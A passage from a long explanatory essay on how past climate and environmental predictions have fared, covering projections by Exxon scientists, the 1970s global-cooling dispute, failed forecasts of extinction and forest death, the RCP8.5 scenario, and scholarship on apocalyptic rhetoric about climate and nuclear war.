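Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes (2023) examined projections that scientists at the oil company Exxon, later ExxonMobil, recorded between 1977 and 2003. They judged between 63% and 83% of them accurate, depending on the test. On average, the company's scientists expected about 0.2°C of warming per decade, very close to the actual rate, and their average skill score was higher than that of any of Hansen's three scenarios. Some of the projections came from outside researchers, so this is not a fully independent test. But the results are hard to attribute to campaigners trying to frighten the public, since an oil company had good reason to hope the warming would be small.

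Sea level has been harder to project. Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues (2025) checked the IPCC's 1996 report, whose middle projection was a rise of almost 8 cm over the next 30 years. The sea rose by about 9 cm. The projection was close partly because errors cancelled, as they had for Mitchell. The report underestimated the contribution from melting ice sheets by more than 2 cm and overestimated other sources. Ice sheets matter most for sea level over the next century, so the close match over the first 30 years is only modest reassurance about later projections.

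Scientists now disagree about whether the planet is warming faster than the models project. Global temperature jumped in 2023, and in 2024 it was about 1.55°C above the level of the late nineteenth century, according to the World Meteorological Organization. Hansen thinks the models project too little warming. He argues that particles from burning fuel had been offsetting more of the warming than most scientists believed, and that their cooling effect shrank when new rules in 2020 cut the sulphur in ships' fuel. Hausfather has replied that current models project some acceleration as countries clean up their air while greenhouse gases keep rising.

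Claudie Beaulieu and colleagues (2024) found that the temperature record up to 2023 was too noisy to establish that warming had sped up since the 1970s. Grant Foster and Stefan Rahmstorf then removed the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanoes and the sun, and found that warming had clearly accelerated, to roughly 0.35°C per decade since about 2015. A decade is a short time for separating a trend from natural swings. If Hansen is right about the particles, researchers will also have to revise their estimates of past forcing, including those behind the score of 14 out of 17.

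### The science behind the cooling idea

Particles were also central to the cooling debate in the 1970s. S. Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider's 1971 projection was the least accurate of the 17 temperature projections, with a skill score of 0.19. They projected far too little warming from carbon dioxide because, Schmidt explains, their calculation left out the way the stratosphere adjusts as carbon dioxide increases and the absorption of sunlight by water vapour. The projection failed the test even after the correction for forcing. Schneider identified the mistake himself in 1975, and the projection he published with Starley Thompson in 1981 scored 0.76.

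Rasool and Schneider's 1971 paper is much better known for what it said about cooling. Factories, vehicles and fires put fine particles into the air, and many of these reflect sunlight and cool the ground. The paper calculated that each extra tonne of carbon dioxide would add less warming than the last, while each extra tonne of particles would add more cooling. If the quantity of particles in the world's air rose fourfold, the temperature might fall by as much as 3.5°C. Rasool and Schneider thought that such a drop could trigger an ice age if it lasted several years, and wrote that a fourfold increase "cannot be ruled out as a possibility". Their projection depended on that increase, which never happened.

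*The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus* (Peterson, Connolley and Fleck, 2008) describes why the question of global cooling seemed urgent. In 1963 Mitchell combined readings from nearly 200 weather stations and found that the world had warmed from the 1880s until about 1940 and had cooled since. Reid Bryson, a climatologist at the University of Wisconsin, blamed pollution. At a meeting in Dallas in 1968, he showed a graph in which dust in the Caucasus rose in step with the Russian economy. Mitchell, who was at the same meeting, disagreed. He calculated that there were too few particles to explain the cooling, though he thought their effect might eventually exceed the warming from carbon dioxide.

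Meanwhile, geologists were working out why ice ages come and go. Slow changes in the Earth's orbit and tilt alter how much sunlight reaches the far north, which makes the ice sheets grow and shrink over tens of thousands of years. In 1976 James Hays and two colleagues concluded that the trend over the next several thousand years was towards more ice in the northern hemisphere, but only if the effects of burning fossil fuels were excluded. Readers who missed that condition or the timescale could easily take the paper for a forecast of an approaching ice age.

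Better data settled most of the argument within a few years. In 1976 two researchers showed that the cooling since the 1940s was largely confined to the northern hemisphere, and that temperatures in the south had been rising. Hansen and his colleagues tested how their model handled airborne particles by simulating the 1963 eruption of Mount Agung in Bali. The model reproduced the size and timing of the cooling that followed, and in 1978 they concluded that greenhouse gases now had the larger effect. Carbon dioxide should also outweigh particles in the long run, because rain soon removes most particles from the lower air, while carbon dioxide builds up for as long as people keep emitting it.

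A panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney reported to the American government in 1979 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would probably warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. The report did not mention an ice age.

### What the magazines made of it

In April 1975 Newsweek published a one-page article, "The Cooling World", which reported ominous signs of a change in the weather. It reported that meteorologists were "almost unanimous" that the cooling would reduce harvests for the rest of the century, and discussed spreading black soot over the Arctic ice to melt it. But none of the four scientists it named predicted future temperatures, and it acknowledged that meteorologists disagreed about the cause and extent of the cooling.

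The article came out just after the food crisis of 1972 to 1974, when the Paddocks' famine forecast still looked plausible. A cooler climate would mean shorter growing seasons, so the cooling story fitted with fears about population. In his popular book *The Cooling* (1976), Lowell Ponte warned of billions of deaths by 2050. Bryson wrote in his preface to the book that, as a scientist, he could accept very few of its pages without questioning their accuracy, precision or balance.

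Other magazines used headlines more alarming than their articles. Science Digest told readers in 1973 to brace themselves for another ice age, then explained that it could be anywhere from two centuries to 2,000 years away. Time suggested in 1974 that odd weather might be a sign of a coming ice age, but the only forecaster it named thought the cooling might be temporary. The New York Times published a story in 1975 saying that major cooling might be ahead, and another that year saying that scientists saw a warming trend.

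Peterson and colleagues cite an explanation from Andrew Revkin, who covered climate for the same newspaper. Reporters need an event to write about, and the events of those years were cold winters. The slow rise in carbon dioxide measured at a Hawaiian volcano was much less newsworthy.

Later writers also sometimes left out parts of the scientific reports they quoted. In 2003 James Schlesinger, a former US energy secretary, quoted a 1972 National Science Board report as saying that the present warm period "should be drawing to an end", leading into the next glacial age. He omitted the words that put that glacial age some 20,000 years away, and the next sentence, in which the board said it was possible or even likely that human interference had already put the climate on a different path. Senator James Inhofe repeated the shortened quotation in the Senate.

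### Counting the papers

To find out what scientists had thought, Peterson, a government climatologist, and his two co-authors searched the archives of Nature, the American Meteorological Society and the journal library JSTOR from 1965 to 1979 for terms such as "global cooling" and "global warming". They also followed up references in the papers they found. They kept papers about climate change over decades to a century, and left out those on causes that nobody clearly expected to grow soon, such as volcanoes or large fleets of supersonic aircraft.

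Most of the papers gave no forecast for a particular year. Since scientists agreed that both carbon dioxide and particles were increasing, the survey counted a paper that calculated warming from carbon dioxide as a warming paper, and one that calculated cooling from particles as a cooling paper. It counted papers as neutral if they considered both effects without favoring either, or concluded that nobody knew enough to make a prediction.

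| Class | Papers | Citations up to 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling | 7 | 325 |
| Neutral | 20 | 424 |
| Warming | 44 | 2,043 |

A single warming paper, by Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald in 1967, had 306 citations, almost as many as all seven cooling papers together.

The balance was less lopsided when Newsweek published its article. Up to the end of 1974, the survey includes 5 cooling papers, 10 neutral and 13 warming. The other 31 warming papers date from 1975 or later. In early 1975, the journals showed no consensus that the planet was about to cool or that it would warm. In a 1977 American government survey, conducted after a severe winter, 24 leading climatologists tended to expect slight warming.

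Peterson told Science News, in *Cooling climate ‘consensus’ of 1970s never was*, that the result had surprised him and his co-authors. He said sceptics had repeated the story so often that "we misremembered the tenor of the times".

### The critics' recount

McFarlane's 2018 blog article *The 1970s Global Cooling Consensus was not a Myth*, which was not peer reviewed, reached the opposite result. He counted 86 cooling papers, 58 neutral and 46 warming over the same 15 years. Excluding neutral papers, he found that 85% of those from 1968 to 1976 supported cooling.

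He is right that classing papers involves judgement and that the original search clearly missed some. It found one paper in Quaternary Research, where he found 19 more and classed 15 of them as cooling. But that journal specialises in the ice ages. Of his 86 cooling papers, 30 mention a possible new ice age or a return to the Little Ice Age, on timescales from a few decades to several thousand years. Papers about cooling thousands of years away are not evidence of what scientists expected by 2000.

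A larger problem is that McFarlane added 119 papers to Peterson's 71, and all but two came from a list that Kenneth Richard had compiled for the sceptical blog NoTricksZone while looking for evidence of a cooling consensus. Kirtley (2018), in *The 1970s Global Cooling Zombie Myth and the Tricks Some People Use*, points out that Richard never described how he searched and added no warming papers to Peterson's 44. Richard also covered 1960 to 1989 and entered some papers twice. McFarlane dropped many of Richard's entries as irrelevant and moved 16 out of the cooling column, but this could not supply the warming papers that Richard had never looked for.

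McFarlane also reclassified 14 papers that he attributes to Peterson's survey, each time towards cooling. One was a 1979 paper by Carl Sagan and colleagues, who estimated that changes in land use might cool the planet by about 1°C by the end of the 21st century. They wrote that this would at least partly offset the warming from carbon dioxide, so it is hard to call the paper a cooling forecast. Even if McFarlane was right about all 14, the original survey would have about 37 warming papers and 15 cooling ones.

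Richard argues in his defence that the scare was less about the future than about cooling that had already happened and the damage it was doing to harvests. This describes the Newsweek article reasonably well, but by saying it he also concedes that most of the papers on his list were not predictions. Thomas Stewart and Michael Glantz give him better support in a 1985 article, which called an approaching ice age the "prevailing view" among scientists in the early 1970s. They were writing closer to the period than Peterson was, but the journals of those years do not support their claim.

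May (2020), a retired petrophysicist, repeats McFarlane's count on his blog and accuses climate scientists of having "fudged" the cooling numbers. Peterson and colleagues printed the name, date and class of every paper they counted, so McFarlane could challenge the entries one by one. The claim that scientists once agreed on global cooling was still common enough in December 2023 that Science Feedback published a correction, *Uncertainties about future climate change in the 1970’s*.

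Scientists have agreed on things that proved false, but global cooling in the 1970s is a poor example. McFarlane argues that if climate scientists agreed on cooling then and were wrong, they could be wrong about warming now. But by his own count, warming papers narrowly outnumbered cooling ones from 1977 to 1979, as measurements of airborne particles improved. Schneider, whose 1971 paper did the most to make an ice age sound possible, had changed his mind by 1975, when the planet had barely begun to warm again.

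## How have predictions of environmental collapse fared?

Most published projections of global warming were about right. Predicting environmental collapse also requires forecasting how a physical change will affect forests, wildlife or societies, and the best-known failures got that step wrong. But part of the difference in accuracy arises because researchers took the warming projections from scientific journals, while the predictions of collapse come mostly from speeches, interviews and newspapers.

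### Seventy-nine predictions of climate catastrophe

*Apocalypse now?* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021) examines 79 predictions of climate catastrophe made since 1970. By the end of 2020 the dates of 48 predictions had passed, and none of them had come true. Rode and Fischbeck had already published the collection as *List of Climate-Related Apocalyptic Predictions* (2019), which they compiled by searching the internet for statements by "various public figures" and analysing the original texts.

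The 11 predictions made before 2000 put the catastrophe 22 years away on average, and the 68 later ones put it 21 years away. Rode and Fischbeck concluded that the apocalypse is always about 20 years off. But the individual predictions varied widely. At least 37 of the later ones had expired by 2020, so more than half had deadlines of 20 years or less, and some distant dates must have raised the average.

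About 43% of the predictions included no mention of uncertainty about the date. Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81% of their predictions, and other people did so in fewer than half of theirs. Predictions with stated uncertainty appeared on fewer web pages, which led Rode and Fischbeck to suggest that the media's bias may be "anti-uncertainty" rather than "anti-science". They advise scientists to make smaller, shorter-term forecasts of many climate variables, state the uncertainty, and build a record that people can check before they are asked to believe a big prediction. They also want forecasters to separate a physical event, such as a rise in sea level, from its consequences, so that a failed prediction of disaster does not discredit sound physics.

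The sample does not represent climate scientists. Rode and Fischbeck's percentages imply that scientists made at least a fifth of the predictions, but an internet search is more likely to find famous people and memorable phrases, and nobody knows how many less memorable predictions it missed. The perfect record of failure is also weaker evidence than it seems, because apocalyptic forecasts are "observed only in their failure".

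Some of these dates are also deadlines for action. Prince Charles, whom Rode and Fischbeck criticise for repeating his warnings with new dates, said in March 2009 that the world had less than 100 months to change its behaviour before it risked catastrophic climate change. The 100 months ended in July 2017. He had not said the catastrophe would happen then, so its absence did not refute him, but it is hard to say what would have.

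### How "twelve years" became a deadline

In October 2018 the IPCC published a special report on warming of 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels. It said the world would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if warming continued at the current rate. It also said countries would have to cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030 to keep warming at or near 1.5°C. The Guardian interpreted the report as a warning that there were only 12 years left to limit climate change catastrophe.

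*Communications*, a chapter by Pearce and Lindemer on how the IPCC deals with the public, describes how the 12-year figure spread. Campaign groups such as Extinction Rebellion and the Sunrise Movement adopted it, and so did the World Economic Forum and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). In January 2019 the American congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said the world would end in 12 years if people did not address climate change, though she later said she had not meant it literally. Several prominent scientists objected that there was no cliff edge in 2030, but the IPCC issued no official clarification.

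The IPCC's report described what it would take to meet a target that governments had chosen. In the slogan, missing that target became a catastrophe, and in Ocasio-Cortez's version it became the end of the world. But warming adds up gradually. According to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), UNEP calculates that every five years of carbon dioxide emissions at the current level adds about 0.1°C to peak warming. Missing the deadline by a year or two would not determine whether civilisation survives, though the added warming would do real harm and may push some ice sheets and coral reefs past recovery.

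The IPCC's own statement is holding up well. *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), by Climate Action Tracker, a research group that assesses governments' climate policies, projects that long-term warming will pass 1.5°C around 2030, at the early end of the IPCC's range. The slogan, read literally, will probably prove wrong in the same year.

### The missing extinctions

Scientists made some of the boldest predictions about extinction. In 1970 Senator Gaylord Nelson, the founder of Earth Day, wrote that Dillon Ripley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, believed 75 to 80% of all animal species would be extinct in 25 years. In *The Sinking Ark* (1979), the ecologist Norman Myers asked readers to suppose that a million species disappeared in the last quarter of the century, or 40,000 a year, which he called far from unlikely. In a 1980 report for President Carter, the biologist Thomas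 Lovejoy estimated that 15 to 20% of all species could be gone by 2000.

The International Union for Conservation of Nature lists about 900 species as extinct since 1500. That figure is certainly too low. Biologists have named perhaps a quarter of the species on Earth, and the union has assessed fewer than a tenth of those. It lists a species as extinct only when there is no reasonable doubt that the last individual has died, and establishing that can take decades of searching. The count also leaves out species that will die out because their remaining habitat is too small to sustain them, a process that can take many years.

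Birds are a better test because so many people watch them. If Ripley had been right, about 7,000 of the roughly 9,000 bird species known at the time would have vanished by 1995. Lovejoy's percentage would mean at least 1,350 bird extinctions by 2000. About 20 bird species disappeared in the last quarter of the twentieth century. Conservationists saved some others, but recent studies put their number in the dozens.

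Lovejoy was thinking mainly of insects and other small tropical animals, many of which live in only one patch of forest, so bird extinctions may understate the loss. Robert Cowie and colleagues (2022) tried to correct for this by extrapolating from land snails, which have suffered badly. They estimated that 7.5 to 13% of known species may have died out since 1500. That is far more than the official list shows, but still less than Lovejoy expected in 20 years.

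Much of the error came from the forecast of how fast people would clear forests. Ecologists often estimate extinctions with the formula *S* = *cA*^*z*, where *S* is the number of species, *A* is the area of habitat, and *c* and *z* are constants, with *z* usually about 0.25. The report for Carter projected that poor countries would lose 40% of their remaining forest by 2000. By this formula, that would eventually eliminate 12% of the forest's species (1 − 0.6^0.25 ≈ 0.12). The UN's food agency estimated that tropical countries were losing about 0.8% of their forest a year in the 1980s. At that rate they would lose 15% of it in 20 years, which would eventually eliminate 4% of its species. Even 4% may be too high. Fangliang He and Stephen Hubbell argued in 2011 that the formula overestimates extinctions, because the area that must be cleared to kill the last member of a species is usually much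 larger than the area that must be searched to find the first.

Ripley's forecast was wrong. Lovejoy's was too high, probably by a large factor, but he was right that clearing tropical forest was the main danger to species. Species are still dying out far faster than they would without people.

### The forests that were supposed to die

In 1981 the German magazine Der Spiegel ran a cover series on dying forests. It quoted the soil scientist Bernhard Ulrich, who said the first large forests would die within five years and could no longer be saved. Ulrich had measured soils in central Germany since the 1960s. He found that acid from air pollution washed nutrients such as magnesium out of the soil and released aluminium, which can poison fine roots.

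Official surveys found damage in 8% of West German forest in 1982, 34% in 1983 and 50% in 1984, which seemed to prove him right. But foresters judged the damage by eye, from how thin a tree's crown looked compared with a healthy one, and the methods changed between surveys. Two-thirds of the damage in 1984 was in the mildest class, and a tree can lose that much foliage in a dry year and recover.

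The five years in Ulrich's prediction ended in 1986, and the large West German forests were still standing. West Germany had ordered big power stations to cut their sulphur emissions in 1983, but most of the equipment for doing so came into use later in the decade, so the order cannot explain why the forests survived to 1986. In 1996 a study led by the forest scientist Heinrich Spiecker found that trees in much of Europe were growing faster than earlier in the century. Nitrogen, partly from the same polluted air, had probably fertilised them.

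Ulrich was right about the soil, and some forests did die. In the Ore Mountains, on the border with Czechoslovakia, fumes from brown-coal power stations killed tens of thousands of hectares of spruce. But he was wrong to extend the danger to forests in general and to put a date on it. Drought and bark beetles killed about half a million hectares of German forest in a little over three years from 2018, but that does not make his forecast correct, because he had named a different cause.

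### Are consequences harder to predict?

People respond to physical changes in ways that are hard to model. According to the World Meteorological Organization, weather disasters killed more than 50,000 people a year in the 1970s and fewer than 20,000 a year in the 2010s, even though the planet had warmed. Better storm warnings and shelters saved many lives. But those totals leave out most heat deaths. Climate Action Tracker estimates that heat killed more than 50,000 people in Europe in the summer of 2026.

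Economists have also struggled to forecast the damage from climate change. A 2024 study from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research projected enormous losses of income. It was retracted in December 2025, after critics found that faulty data from one country, Uzbekistan, had a large effect on the results. Gulf Today's opinion column *One retracted study doesn’t cancel climate science* (2025) reports that a change in how the researchers measured inflation cut the estimated loss from 17% to about 6% in 2050, and from 60% to roughly 15% in 2100. Events have not refuted either estimate, but a forecast that shrinks by three-quarters after one adjustment is a poor basis for policy.

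Forecasts of physical change can also fail. In 2012 the Cambridge oceanographer Peter Wadhams predicted that the Arctic Ocean would lose its summer ice by 2015 or 2016. He had extrapolated from the recent decline in the ice, whereas most climate models projected a slower loss. In September 2016 ice still covered more than 4 million square kilometres.

Predictions of consequences do not always err towards alarm, either. The climate scientists Hausfather, Peters and Forster point out in *On the death of RCP8.5* that the IPCC has raised its assessment of the risks at any given level of warming. The record is therefore a reason to distrust predictions that society will collapse by a particular date, but it does not show that warming will do little harm.

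### The dispute over the worst cases

In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Kemp, Xu and colleagues asked whether climate change could cause worldwide societal collapse or even human extinction, a question they called "dangerously underexplored". They think researchers concentrate on lower levels of warming because governments have set targets of 1.5 and 2°C, and because climate scientists prefer to "err on the side of least drama". The paper suggests that crop failures, extreme weather, disease and war could make one another worse, but it gives no probability of collapse. In a Climate Matters piece also titled *Climate Endgame* (2022), one climate scientist complained that newspapers nonetheless seemed to suggest the world was heading for catastrophe.

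Roger Pielke Jr., who also criticized Hansen's forecasts, objected that the paper by Kemp's team relied on outdated figures. In *Are we focusing too little on a climate apocalypse?* he writes that it cited an upper estimate of 3.9°C of warming by 2100, based on 2015 data, although 2021 data gave 2.9°C.

His larger complaint is about a scenario called RCP8.5, in which carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and coal use rises fivefold. The name refers to a radiative forcing of 8.5 watts per square metre. Hausfather and colleagues explain that modellers chose it in 2011 from around the 90th percentile of scenarios without new climate policy. Many researchers then described it as "business as usual", partly because the people who built the scenarios and those who used them communicated badly. *RCP8.5 Is Officially Dead* (Pielke, 2026) quotes two senior American scientists who wrote as late as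 2021 that the description "remains 100% accurate".

In April 2026, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues published *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7*, a new framework that dropped emissions as high as those in RCP8.5. They called such emissions implausible because of cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent trends in emissions. President Trump said the UN's projections had been "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!". But RCP8.5 was a scenario, and the mistake was to treat it as the likely future.

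| Path of emissions | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|
| RCP8.5 | About 4.5°C |
| Average of older scenarios without new climate policy | About 3.5°C |
| New high scenario, in which governments roll back policies | About 3.3°C (range 2.5 to 4.4°C) |
| New medium scenario, close to current policies | About 2.8°C (range 2.1 to 3.7°C) |
| Current policies, as estimated in late 2026 | 2.7°C (Climate Action Tracker) or 2.8°C (UNEP) |
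| Countries meet their pledges for 2030 and 2035 | 2.6°C |
| Countries also meet their long-term net-zero targets | 2.1°C |

The figures for the new scenarios come from provisional versions. Pielke reported in July that the final high scenario has less than half the carbon dioxide of RCP8.5.

Hausfather and colleagues estimate that policy and technology have lowered expected warming by about 0.7°C, much less than the 1.7°C that a comparison with RCP8.5 would suggest. Progress has also stalled. Climate Action Tracker's estimate of warming under current policies rose from 2.6 to 2.7°C in November 2026, mostly because of better data rather than new government decisions.

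Kemp and Pielke can both be right. Researchers ran too many studies on an emissions path that was never likely, and few of them asked what would happen to states and food supplies if the planet became very hot. It could become that hot without extreme emissions if the climate proves more sensitive than expected. Even in the new medium scenario, Hausfather and colleagues estimate about a 2% chance that warming reaches 4°C by 2100. Their range implies roughly a one in three chance of passing 3°C, Kemp's team's threshold for extreme climate change.

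In a memo of 28 October 2025, *Three tough truths about climate*, Bill Gates rejected what he called the "doomsday view" and wrote that global warming "will not lead to humanity's demise" (Aton 2025, *Bill Gates soft-pedals on climate in new memo*). He called climate change serious, but wanted governments to judge their policies by human welfare and to protect spending on health and farming in poor countries. The geographer Mike Hulme agreed, and said he had made similar arguments for years. The economist Gernot Wagner called the memo "less blueprint than Rorschach test", because anyone could quote the parts they liked.

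Gates is probably right that humanity will survive climate change, and few climate scientists have forecast otherwise. But his claim doesn't contradict Climate Action Tracker, which calls the likely consequences of 2.7°C of warming "catastrophic and unbearable", and it doesn't answer Kemp's question about what would happen at 4°C.

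## Does calling these warnings apocalyptic explain them or refute them?

Ehrlich warned that humanity had 15 years left, and Ocasio-Cortez that the world had 12. Both reminded many listeners of preachers, and some scholars interpret secular warnings as versions of religious belief about the end of the world. This apocalyptic reading can help explain why a warning took the form it did, or support a criticism of its political effects. Most scholars of the subject use it in these ways, while the writers who use it to dismiss warnings as false are mostly commentators.

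### Religion and the bomb

On 25 July 1945, nine days after the first atomic bomb test and before the bomb had been used in war, President Truman wrote in his diary that it might be the "fire destruction" prophesied in the time of Noah.

For *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985), the historian Paul Boyer studied how Americans reacted over the next five years, using newspapers, sermons, opinion polls, cartoons and song lyrics. He found that atomic scientists had deliberately encouraged fear to win support for international control of the bomb, and that the same fear later helped build public support for a larger American arsenal. In *When Time Shall Be No More* (1992), he studied popular books on Bible prophecy. Prophecy writers interpreted a line in the Second Letter of Peter, which says that the elements "shall melt with fervent heat", as a prediction of nuclear war. Boyer thought the danger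 of nuclear war was real, and worried that people who believed God had already planned it would see no point in trying to prevent it.

The historian Lisa Vox found that religious and scientific accounts of the end of the world had developed alongside each other in the United States since the late nineteenth century. After 1945 both focused on nuclear war and environmental destruction, although the people who held them usually disagreed about politics. Science could also influence religion. For example, readers could take Peter's ancient verse for a description of an atomic bomb only after the bomb existed.

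In *Nuclear Fear* (1988), Spencer Weart, a physicist who became a historian, traced images of atomic energy through journalism, fiction and film. Many of the images were older than the atomic bomb. In 1903, 35 years before nuclear fission was discovered, the chemist Frederick Soddy described the Earth as a storehouse of explosives waiting for a detonator. Weart thought the danger from nuclear bombs was real, but he argued that old stories about forbidden knowledge and mad scientists had made people fear nuclear power stations almost as if they were bombs.

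### Environmental writing and the news

*Silent Spring* (1962), Rachel Carson's book about pesticides, begins with a town where the birds have stopped singing. Carson says that the town does not exist, but that each of its misfortunes has happened somewhere. Jimmie Killingsworth and Jacqueline Palmer studied this kind of writing, from Carson and Ehrlich to global warming, in a 1996 chapter, "Millennial Ecology". They found that environmentalists used stories about the end of the world to attack the story that people make steady progress by mastering nature. Writing about global warming was milder, because it left people time to change their behaviour. Killingsworth and Palmer studied how the stories worked, and did not treat their form as evidence against the science. They also thought it very hard to predict how a given audience would react.

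Opponents of environmentalists tell apocalyptic stories too. Monsanto, which made pesticides, answered Carson with "The Desolate Year", about an America overrun by insects. *Industrial Apocalyptic* (Peeples, Bsumek and colleagues, 2014) describes a television advertisement in which the coal industry claimed that new regulations would put tens of thousands of Americans out of work and could triple the price of electricity. Tens of thousands of coal jobs did disappear over the following decade, though cheap natural gas was a larger cause than regulation, and electricity prices did not come close to tripling. Peeples and her co-authors argue that journalists who call only environmentalists apocalyptic make industry look like the reasonable centre.

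Christina Foust and William Murphy examined 105 articles about global warming published between 1997 and 2007 in The New York Times, The Washington Post, Time and USA Today. They distinguished a "tragic" version of the story, in which catastrophe is fated, from a "comic" one, in which people have made a mistake they can still partly correct. A single verb could make the difference, since readers can do more about a flood that "could" happen than about one that "will". Foust and Murphy accepted that the danger was real and wanted emissions cut. In 2009, nine years before the 12-year slogan spread, they advised writers against ultimatums that gave the public ten years to act.

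They selected only articles containing the word "catastrophe", so their sample cannot show how common such coverage was. They also did not ask readers whether the tragic version left them feeling resigned. And a reporter should choose between "will" and "could" according to the evidence, whatever the effect on readers.

The religion scholar Frances Flannery, in *Why We Must Stop Saying “Climate Apocalypse”*, makes a similar case. She accepts that most scientists expect a severe transformation, but objects to the phrase because she thinks it hinders effective action. Carl Cassegård and Håkan Thörn, whose work *Introduction—A Common Structure* discusses, think mainstream climate politics now uses the possible end of the world to win support. If they are right, apocalyptic language doesn't reliably show what the people using it privately expect.

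### Three European fears of climate

Hulme, the geographer who welcomed Gates's memo, has made the most ambitious of these arguments. *The conquering of climate* (Hulme, 2008) compares three periods in which Europeans feared the climate. Until the late eighteenth century, many people took extreme weather for God's judgement. After a storm killed 8,000 people in southern England in November 1703, the country held a day of fasting. Victorians feared that tropical heat would damage settlers' health and morals. People now fear a future climate catastrophe. Hulme thinks the two older fears faded as European culture changed, and he expects the third to fade in the same way.

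Hulme points out that the first scientists to study warming from carbon dioxide did not fear it. In 1906 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius looked forward to better climates and larger harvests, and in 1938 the engineer Guy Callendar was glad that warming would delay the return of the glaciers. Hulme infers that the fear depends heavily on the culture around the science. But the science changed as well. Arrhenius expected industry to take several centuries to change the air noticeably, and warming at that pace would give farmers and cities far more time to adapt than they have now.

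Hulme's historical examples also show that people can be in danger even when they explain the danger wrongly. When the Laki fissure in Iceland erupted in 1783, a dry fog spread over Europe, and some people in England thought the Day of Judgement had come. They were wrong about the cause, but the eruption led to a famine that killed about a fifth of Iceland's population. The fear of tropical climates faded partly because, as Hulme says, better medicine and air conditioning made the tropics safer for Europeans.

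Hulme accepts that people are warming the planet. In *Climate change* (2009), he writes that his argument gives nobody grounds for denying this, though he doubts that controlling the climate should be the first political priority. In Rorotoko's *Why We Disagree About Climate Change* (2009), he describes Eden and the apocalypse as two of the "myths" people use to talk about climate, and hopes readers will recognise the truths in them.

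### From explaining to dismissing

The novelist Michael Crichton found the same myths in environmentalism six years before Hulme's book, but drew a very different conclusion. In a 2003 speech in San Francisco, he said environmentalism had its own Eden, fall from grace and judgement day. He called it a religion and argued that its believers paid little attention to facts.

James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research institute, is even more direct about AI. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, he writes that the question about people who warn of extinction "is not whether they are right, since they are not". He asks instead why they say it, and his answers include lingering fear of nuclear war, a loss of faith in democratic government, and an internet that rewards frightening stories. Landau-Taylor's theory that the public wants such stories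 is similar. Any of these explanations could be correct, but Lewis offers them after deciding that the warning is false, and he bases that decision mainly on a list of earlier panics.

One item on the list is a poor choice. Lewis mocks a commentator's 2019 forecast that tens of millions would die quickly in the next pandemic, and replies that Covid-19 killed 7 million in three years. Governments reported roughly that many deaths, but the World Health Organization estimated nearly 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, and some estimates for the whole pandemic are well above 20 million.

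Lewis makes an exception for nuclear war, because thousands of warheads on fast missiles would have killed hundreds of millions of people. The exception is sensible, but it undermines his method. Nuclear war inspired at least as many frightening films and sermons as any other danger he mentions, yet he judges it by what the weapons could do.

The Breakthrough Institute's *After Revelatory Environmentalism* comes close to dismissing environmental apocalypticism by treating it as a belief that survives its failed predictions. It is more useful where it disputes a particular claim. In *The Uninhabitable Earth* (2019), the journalist David Wallace-Wells blamed a warming climate for kidney disease among sugarcane workers in El Salvador. The essay argues that ash from burned cane is the more likely cause. Many researchers still consider heat and dehydration the main causes, but doctors can settle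 the question by studying the workers.

### What the origin of a belief can show

The chemist August Kekulé said he worked out the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. Other chemists accepted the ring because it explained their experiments, and the dream was not evidence for or against it. Concluding that a belief is false because of where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy.

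But the origin of a belief can matter when other people rely on the believer's word. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 1% chance that a danger is real, and then hears a prophet announce it. If the prophet announces 90% of real dangers and 10% of imaginary ones, the reader should raise the estimate to about 8%. If the prophet announces 90% of both, the estimate should stay at 1%, because the announcement is not evidence either way.

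If a critic shows that someone would have believed in the danger whether or not it was real, that person's alarm is not evidence of danger. The reader should then go back to 1%, not down to zero. Likewise, the calm of people who would have dismissed any warning is not evidence of safety. This doesn't affect evidence that others can check, such as a measurement of carbon dioxide.

Sometimes the history of a belief makes it more credible. CDAMM's *Environmental Millenarianism*, an entry in a reference work on apocalyptic movements, notes that the American military funded much of the early research on the atmosphere to learn the best conditions for exploding nuclear weapons and the possible consequences. The military had no obvious reason to want evidence that burning oil was harmful.

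### Nuclear weapons as a test

The writers on Bible prophecy would have expected the end of the world with or without the bomb, so their certainty that nuclear war was coming should not have changed anyone's estimate of the danger.

Military planners had different reasons for expecting a nuclear war to cause mass death. In 1961 the White House asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, how many people would die if the United States carried out its plan for general war. Daniel Ellsberg, a defence analyst who drafted the question, later wrote that they expected 325 million deaths in the Soviet Union and China within six months. Including deaths in neighbouring and allied countries, the total was about 600 million. The Joint Chiefs were not campaigning for disarmament and were prepared to carry out the plan if the president ordered it. Their estimate depended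 on the number of warheads, the size of the cities and the spread of fallout, so it would have been the same without any religious warnings about the bomb.

People therefore used religious imagery to describe a war that really could have killed hundreds of millions, and the imagery was no evidence that it couldn't. The imagery may still help explain why so many people went from saying that a war would kill hundreds of millions to saying that it would kill everyone. The Joint Chiefs estimated that a war would kill about a fifth of the world's population at the time, and their estimate did not address how likely war was.

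### Fears of the 1920s

People were afraid of atomic extinction before anyone knew how to build an atomic bomb. *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule* (Harper, 2024) compares the fears of the 1920s with those of the 2020s. Both followed a pandemic and came during a time of rapid technological change. In 1924 Winston Churchill argued in his essay "Shall We All Commit Suicide?" that humanity now had the tools to exterminate itself. The novelist H. G. Wells and the biologist J. B. S. Haldane wrote in similar terms. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), artificial workers wipe out the human race. When the play opened in Tokyo in 1923, it alarmed a biology professor, Makoto Nishimura, so much that he set out to build a benevolent robot.

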